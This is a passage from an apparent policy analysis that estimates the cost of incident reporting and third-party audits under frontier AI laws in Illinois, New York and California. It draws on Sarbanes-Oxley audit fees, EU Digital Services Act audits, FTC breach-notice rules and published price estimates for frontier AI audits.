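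No figure for the cost of complying with frontier AI laws seems to have come out of the filing. That is weak evidence that the cost is small, because companies have to disclose what matters to investors, and Anthropic did disclose computing commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. But a moderate cost could also go unreported. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, even $20 million a year would be about 0.03 percent of sales, too little to list separately. The same amount would be even harder to find in the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, which have many other laws to comply with.

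Developers' employees are best placed to give a cost figure, but they too would have to estimate it unless their colleagues record their hours separately for each law. A safety researcher who spends a week on a risk assessment has no reason to note how much of that time was for New York's law. Some outside experts now have a closer view of the work. In November, Singer and colleagues published a report on implementing SB 53. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. They may learn in these jobs how much work compliance takes, but their new employers have a stake in the answer.

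## What comparable audit and reporting rules have cost

Nobody has yet paid for an audit under Illinois SB 315, but older laws give some idea of the price. American public companies have paid auditors to check their financial controls since 2004, and the largest online platforms in Europe pay for yearly audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. American data breach rules are the nearest precedent for the cost of reporting one incident to several authorities.

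### Audits of financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a public company's managers to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment, much as Illinois will require an outside auditor to check a developer's compliance controls. Smaller companies are exempt from the auditor's check until they grow too large, so researchers can compare their audit fees before and after they lose the exemption.

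GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) made this comparison for 98 companies, using fees from 2019 to 2023. The median fee increase was $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption. Fees also rose by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for an early check, and $47,000 the year after. GAO used total audit fees because auditors don't bill separately for the check, so part of the increase may reflect the companies' growth. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies subject to the check paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. It warns that the sample doesn't represent public companies in general.

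Most frontier developers are much larger than a company that has just outgrown this exemption. GAO cites a 2023 survey of more than 500 respondents by the consulting firm Protiviti, in which companies with over $10 billion in revenue spent about $1.8 million a year on compliance, excluding auditors' fees. An earlier survey suggests that those fees make up almost half of Section 404 costs. If that proportion still holds, the largest companies pay their auditors roughly another $1.8 million a year. The two surveys are ten years apart and covered different companies, so the result is only a rough upper figure.

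Representative Ann Wagner, to whom GAO addressed its report, has estimated that Section 404(b) often costs a company more than $1 million a year, according to the accounting firm Rehmann's *Understanding internal control audits and their impact on smaller public companies*. Her figure is over four times GAO's median, but the two may measure different things. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 in audit fees and $400,000 in internal costs, a total close to Wagner's figure.

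Audits cost small companies far more relative to their size. In 2006, GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. At 13 cents per $100, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $650,000, although that figure is for a full financial audit.

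The first companies to go through the check paid the most. One study that GAO reviewed found that audit fees rose by more than 50 percent when companies became subject to it between 2004 and 2007, compared with 13 percent in GAO's recent sample. Experience explains part of the difference, but regulators also rewrote the auditing standard in 2007 to remove procedures they considered unnecessary. Protiviti's surveys show that internal costs stayed flat from 2016 to 2023, and a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors' hours on testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024. Its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed stricter inspections of auditors, but the inspectors said their approach hadn't changed.

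Dividing that company's fees by its hours gives about $375 an hour in 2024. At that rate, the median increase of $219,000 that GAO reported would cover about three weeks of work by five auditors.

### Audits and fees under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires a yearly outside audit of every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The second round of audits, for 2024 and 2025, covered 23 services, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In some ways the DSA audit is closer to the Illinois audit than Sarbanes-Oxley is, because it covers few companies, mostly very large technology ones, and the auditor reports publicly on whether each one followed the law.

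No platform or auditor appears to have published the price of an audit. When the Commission proposed the law in December 2020, it estimated that each very large platform would pay between €55,000 and €545,000 a year, or about $64,000 to $632,000 at $1.16 to the euro. That estimate seems too low. A month before the proposal, the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2020) had called the draft's assessment of compliance costs "insufficient". Some of the finished audit reports also run to more than 200 pages. At $375 an hour, $64,000 would buy only about 170 hours, or a month of one auditor's time, which is hardly enough to check a global platform against the whole law.

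Industry's figures are much higher but cover much more than audits. CCIA (2025) puts the DSA's direct compliance costs for American companies at $750 million a year. It also attributes about $1 billion a year to the Digital Markets Act, a related competition law. Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025) reports that the Commission had predicted about €10 million for that law across all the companies covered. CCIA represents some of the companies that pay these costs, and nobody has published the auditors' share of its totals. Even a tenth of the $750 million, divided among audits of 15 services, would be $5 million per audit.

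*5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* (Scott, 2024) found that three accounting firms, KPMG, Deloitte and EY, carried out nearly all of the first audits under the Act. They relied almost entirely on the platforms' existing internal processes. The consulting firm FTI concluded that X gave outside researchers the data access the law requires, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to do so. An auditor can therefore keep the price down by accepting the company's own account, and requiring more independent testing would make audits more expensive.

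Every platform except Wikipedia failed its first audit overall, even though the companies met more than 85 percent of the requirements on average. They then agreed to change their procedures. A developer may also have to pay to fix problems its Illinois auditor finds, and no estimate of the auditor's fee includes that cost.

The platforms also pay for their own supervision, as developers will in New York and Illinois. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, reports that the Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its costs for 2025. The Commission needed only €42.6 million, according to its *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026), and will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. In 2025 it charged €54.8 million for 24 services, or about €2.3 million each on average.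 Half of its actual spending went on staff and most of the rest on computer systems, outside experts and agreements with other EU bodies, so a state regulator's fees may be hard to predict from its headcount.

The law caps a company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide yearly profit. A company would need $800 million in profit to be charged $400,000, the equal share in the earlier New York example, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Companies have also sued over how the bill is divided. Meta and TikTok won a ruling against the Commission in September 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Both cases are on appeal and were among eleven still open when the Commission reported in March 2026. A dispute over what New York means by "pro rata" could easily cost a developer more than a year's assessment.

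### What one more breach notice adds

State laws already required many companies to report data breaches when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, added its own reporting requirement in 2023 for car dealers, collection agencies and other financial businesses that aren't banks. When someone takes the unencrypted data of at least 500 customers, the business has 30 days to fill in an online form with its contact details, the kinds of data taken, the dates, the number of people affected and a short description of the breach.

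In *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2023), the FTC called the burden on each business minimal because the form is short, any basic investigation would turn up the information it requires, and many businesses would already be writing similar notices to customers and states. In its paperwork statement, the agency also expected "little additional burden" where state law already requires a notice. The FTC was defending its own rule, and it based these arguments on the contents of the forms, not on measurements of how long businesses took.

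Trade groups replied that the rule duplicated state laws and would be burdensome where it differed from them. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) identified a costly difference. State breach laws cover listed types of data, such as Social Security numbers and passwords, while the FTC's rule also covers basic contact details. If a thief copied the names and phone numbers of 800 customers from a car dealer's loan files, the dealer might owe no state notices but would still have to report to the FTC. The dealer must therefore investigate incidents it could previously have closed. Alston & Bird (2023) advised companies to account for the FTC's rule separately from state rules.

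As with the FTC's rule, the cost of reporting to one more authority therefore depends on whether it requires reports of the same events. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that has written a report for one state might need two more hours to adapt and send it to another, which would cost $1,000 at $500 an hour. The EU Code defines incidents differently. If a lawyer needed 30 hours for a separate analysis, that would cost $15,000 at the same rate. Both hour figures are invented for illustration.

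Vague definitions also make compliance more expensive. The FTC first proposed requiring businesses to report a breach only if the data had been misused or was likely to be. It dropped that test partly because businesses would have struggled to apply it, and now requires a report whenever someone acquires the data. The frontier laws still depend on judgments such as whether a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

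Regulators could save companies some of this work by using reports already filed elsewhere. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, suggested that the FTC read the notices companies had already sent to states and consumers. The FTC refused because searching for them would take staff away from enforcement. Frontier incident reports are confidential, so one state can't simply look up another's, but the three states could agree to share them.

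### How a frontier audit differs

| | Sarbanes-Oxley audit | DSA audit | Data-breach notices | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Thousands of companies | About 24 services | Businesses that hold customers' data | Perhaps 5 to 10 developers |
| Standards | Detailed standard, revised in 2007 | EU rules on how to audit | Established forms and definitions | General auditing standards |
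| Who does the work | Established accounting firms | Mostly three accounting firms | The company and its lawyers | Few firms with the technical expertise |
| Secret material | Financial records | Internal systems and user data | Little | Unredacted safety and security documents |

Most of these differences should make the Illinois audit more expensive. An accounting firm can spread the cost of training and methods over thousands of financial audits, but a frontier auditor may have only a handful of clients. If an auditor spent $1 million on preparation and recovered the money from five audits, each would cost $200,000 more. With 100 audits, each would cost $10,000 more. An Illinois auditor may also begin with no knowledge of the developer, whereas a Sarbanes-Oxley auditor already knows the company because it checks the controls and the accounts in one combined audit.

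The main reason an Illinois audit might cost less is its narrower scope. An auditor of a large company's financial controls has to check many offices and subsidiaries, and a DSA auditor has to cover everything from advertising to the removal of illegal posts. The Illinois auditor mainly has to check one framework, a few transparency reports and the controls behind them. Restrictions on access will slow that work, but there should be fewer documents to read.

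The breach rules are a better comparison because sending a notice requires no outside supplier. Their main weakness is that they give a business 30 days to report to the FTC, while New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours.

### The market for frontier AI auditors

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) names finding enough qualified auditors as one of the problems. AVERI plans some pilot audits but won't fill that gap itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as an action-oriented think tank that isn't exactly trying to be the auditor.

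The only published prices for frontier AI audits seem to be the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system from outside and reads some internal documents, over a few weeks or months | $300,000–$600,000 |
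| 2 | Repeats some of the company's tests, reads its decision records and interviews staff, over several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Monitors the company continuously, with access to all its models | Several million dollars a year |

The estimates have "very high uncertainty". The paper's contributors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. They know what this work involves, but they may have a conflict of interest because their employers might sell audits. According to the paper, only the first level was achievable immediately as of January. The second should be achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and the other two would take longer.

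The Illinois audit doesn't fit any one level, because the auditor needs the internal records typical of level 2 but doesn't have to repeat the company's tests. The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to go further and verify that safeguards work, which would raise the price. Cooley also advises developers to consider legal privilege before the audit because the findings could become evidence in a lawsuit, and following that advice adds legal fees to the cost of the audit.

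Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, as Levi and colleagues note, but there is no established standard for applying these to a frontier AI framework. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program and a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects accounting firms. Until something like that exists, each auditor will have to agree on methods with its client, and the first few audits could vary a lot in depth and price.

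The big accounting firms could enter the market, since they have the staff and experience with the DSA. They would still need experts in frontier model safety, and the Illinois rule against financial interests might exclude some of the firms. Scott found that many DSA auditors already had relationships with the platforms they audited. If Illinois counts a consulting contract as a financial interest, a firm that consults for a developer may be unable to audit it.

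### A range for one yearly audit

The three sources of audit prices give these figures for the auditor's fee alone.

| Source | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $219,000 (GAO's median increase) | $1.8 million (rough figure for the largest companies) |
| Digital Services Act | $64,000 (Commission estimate) | $632,000 (Commission estimate) |
| Frontier audit proposal | $300,000 (bottom of level 1) | $1 million (bottom of level 2) |
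| Middle figure | $219,000 | $1 million |

Taking the middle figure in each column prevents one extreme source from setting the range. The results look plausible when converted into auditors' time. At $375 an hour, $1 million would pay five auditors for about 13 weeks, and $219,000 would pay them for about three weeks. Either would be enough to read the documents and interview staff, but three weeks would leave little time for disputes over access.

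The developer's own time adds $30,000 to the low case, based on the earlier simulated estimate of 300 hours at a lawyer's wage. It adds $1 million to the high case, because experience under Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that a company's internal costs roughly match its auditor's fee. The $1 million is a generous allowance, since part of that internal spending goes on the managers' own assessment, and developers that follow the EU Code already assess their own frameworks. One yearly Illinois audit would therefore cost about $250,000 to $2 million.

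The first audit will probably cost more than the second because the auditor has to learn how the company works and the developer has to set up secure access. But recent Sarbanes-Oxley fees levelled off without falling much, so it would be unwise to count on large savings later. For a company with $500 million in revenue, an audit's estimated cost is 0.05 to 0.4 percent of revenue. At the top of that range, the audit would cost twice the maximum fine for a first violation. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) lists failing to obtain an audit as a violation. Fines for later violations can be higher, so skipping audits would be a poor way to save money.

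### Whether the comparisons decide the answer

Leaving out each comparison in turn tests how much the choice of comparison matters. This is fairer than quoting only the Commission's $64,000, which would make the audit look cheap, or only the $3 million that one company told GAO it pays its auditors, which would make it look expensive. With only two price sources left, the middle figure is their average. Leaving out Sarbanes-Oxley also removes the basis for assuming that internal costs match the fee, so the high case instead estimates internal costs as 400 hours at $500 an hour.

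| Comparison left out | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $2 million |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $210,000 | $1 million |
| Digital Services Act | $290,000 | $2.8 million |
| Frontier audit proposal | $170,000 | $2.4 million |
| Data-breach rules | $250,000 | $2 million |

The low figure stays between $170,000 and $290,000 whichever comparison is left out. The high figure is less stable. Leaving out Sarbanes-Oxley changes it most, because both the largest fee and the assumption about internal costs come from that comparison. Leaving out the breach rules changes neither figure, because they concern reporting, not audit prices.

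This test can't detect errors in the figures themselves. If DSA audits cost $5 million each, as in the invented split of CCIA's total, the middle of the three high fees would rise to $1.8 million and the top of the range to $3.6 million. One published invoice from a DSA audit would resolve more of this uncertainty than another comparison would.
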